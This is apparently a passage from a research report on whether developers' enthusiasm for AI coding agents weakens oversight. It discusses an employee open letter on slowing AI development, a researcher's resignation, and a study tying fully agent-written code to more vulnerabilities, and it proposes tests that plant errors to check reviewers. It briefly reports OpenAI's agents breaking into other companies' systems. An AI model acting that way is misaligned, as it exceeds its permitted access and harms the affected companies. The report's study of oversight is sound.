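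The number of signatories passed 1,200 the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted companies to have the means to slow down later, particularly if AI systems began to design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

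Claude was already writing most of the code that Anthropic merged, so the signatories from that company very probably included people who relied on agents every day. Enthusiasm for a tool and alarm about where it leads can clearly exist in the same company, and probably in the same person. Altman is a prominent supporter of rapid AI development. But after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, he called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said the world might have to pace AI development.

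But the letter is weak evidence about how people use their own agents. It concerns what governments and companies should be able to do in the future, and someone could sign it and still turn on auto-approve. The signatories also asked little of their employers. OpenAI itself endorsed the goal, in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. To find out whether worried staff are more careful, someone would have to compare the signatories' permission settings and reviews with those of colleagues who didn't sign.

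Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had been there for four months, after working at OpenAI. He told Axios (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he said. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were.

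Coxon blamed competition. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios he hadn't seen the company compromise safety, but feared that a company under that pressure would eventually cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. As at Amazon, pressure as well as enthusiasm could therefore loosen the rules for AI, even when the people involved have serious doubts about it.

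### Testing the link between enthusiasm and incidents

The *SWE-chat* study comes closest to connecting hands-off use with harm. Baumann and colleagues used a tool to scan code for security weaknesses before and after each commit. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, developers introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as in sessions where people wrote all of it, and about 3.2 times as many as in sessions where people and agents shared the writing. These hands-off sessions grew from less than 20% of all sessions in February 2026 to more than half in recent months.

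Baumann and colleagues call these sessions vibe coding because of who wrote the code, whether or not anyone read it. In 36.7% of them, the user behaved like an "expert nitpicker" who corrected the agent meticulously. Developers also chose how to work, so they may have left agents alone mainly on quick prototypes where security mattered less. The logs also don't measure how the developers felt about their tools. The study provides reasonable evidence that fully agent-written code carried more vulnerabilities in these projects, but none that enthusiasm was the reason.

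To measure enthusiasm, researchers could ask developers how much they like their agents, how far they rely on them and how often they keep going after they meant to stop. They could do this before looking at any logs, then record each person's permission settings, refusals and session lengths. They could also record any usage target set by a manager, because otherwise they might mistake pressure to use agents for enthusiasm.

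*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing how well reviewers check an agent's work by giving them proposals that contain a material mistake, and having the system block the action before it can have any effect. Researchers could plant such proposals at random points in a session to separate the effect of a long evening from differences between people who work long evenings and people who don't. The paper also notes that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows.

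Such a test is feasible. Suppose the less enthusiastic half of developers catch 14% of planted errors and the more enthusiastic half catch 9%. With one planted error per person, a study would need about 630 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 1,260, is slightly more than Anthropic's experiment had.

Real incidents are much rarer, so studying them would take more data. If one session in 1,000 ended in a serious incident, and enthusiasm raised that rate by half, researchers would need about 78,000 sessions in each group, and more if many came from the same people. An AI company's logs could supply that many. Researchers would have to count incidents per session or per action as well as per person, because an enthusiast who runs three times as many sessions as other developers will have three times as many incidents even if they are just as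 careful in each one.

Even a clear correlation could have another cause, since enthusiasts may take on more ambitious and riskier work. Researchers can't randomly assign enthusiasm, but a company could randomly choose some teams to drop their usage targets and others to have their sessions pause after two hours. If only the second group got better at catching planted errors, long sessions would explain missed errors better than pressure from managers would.
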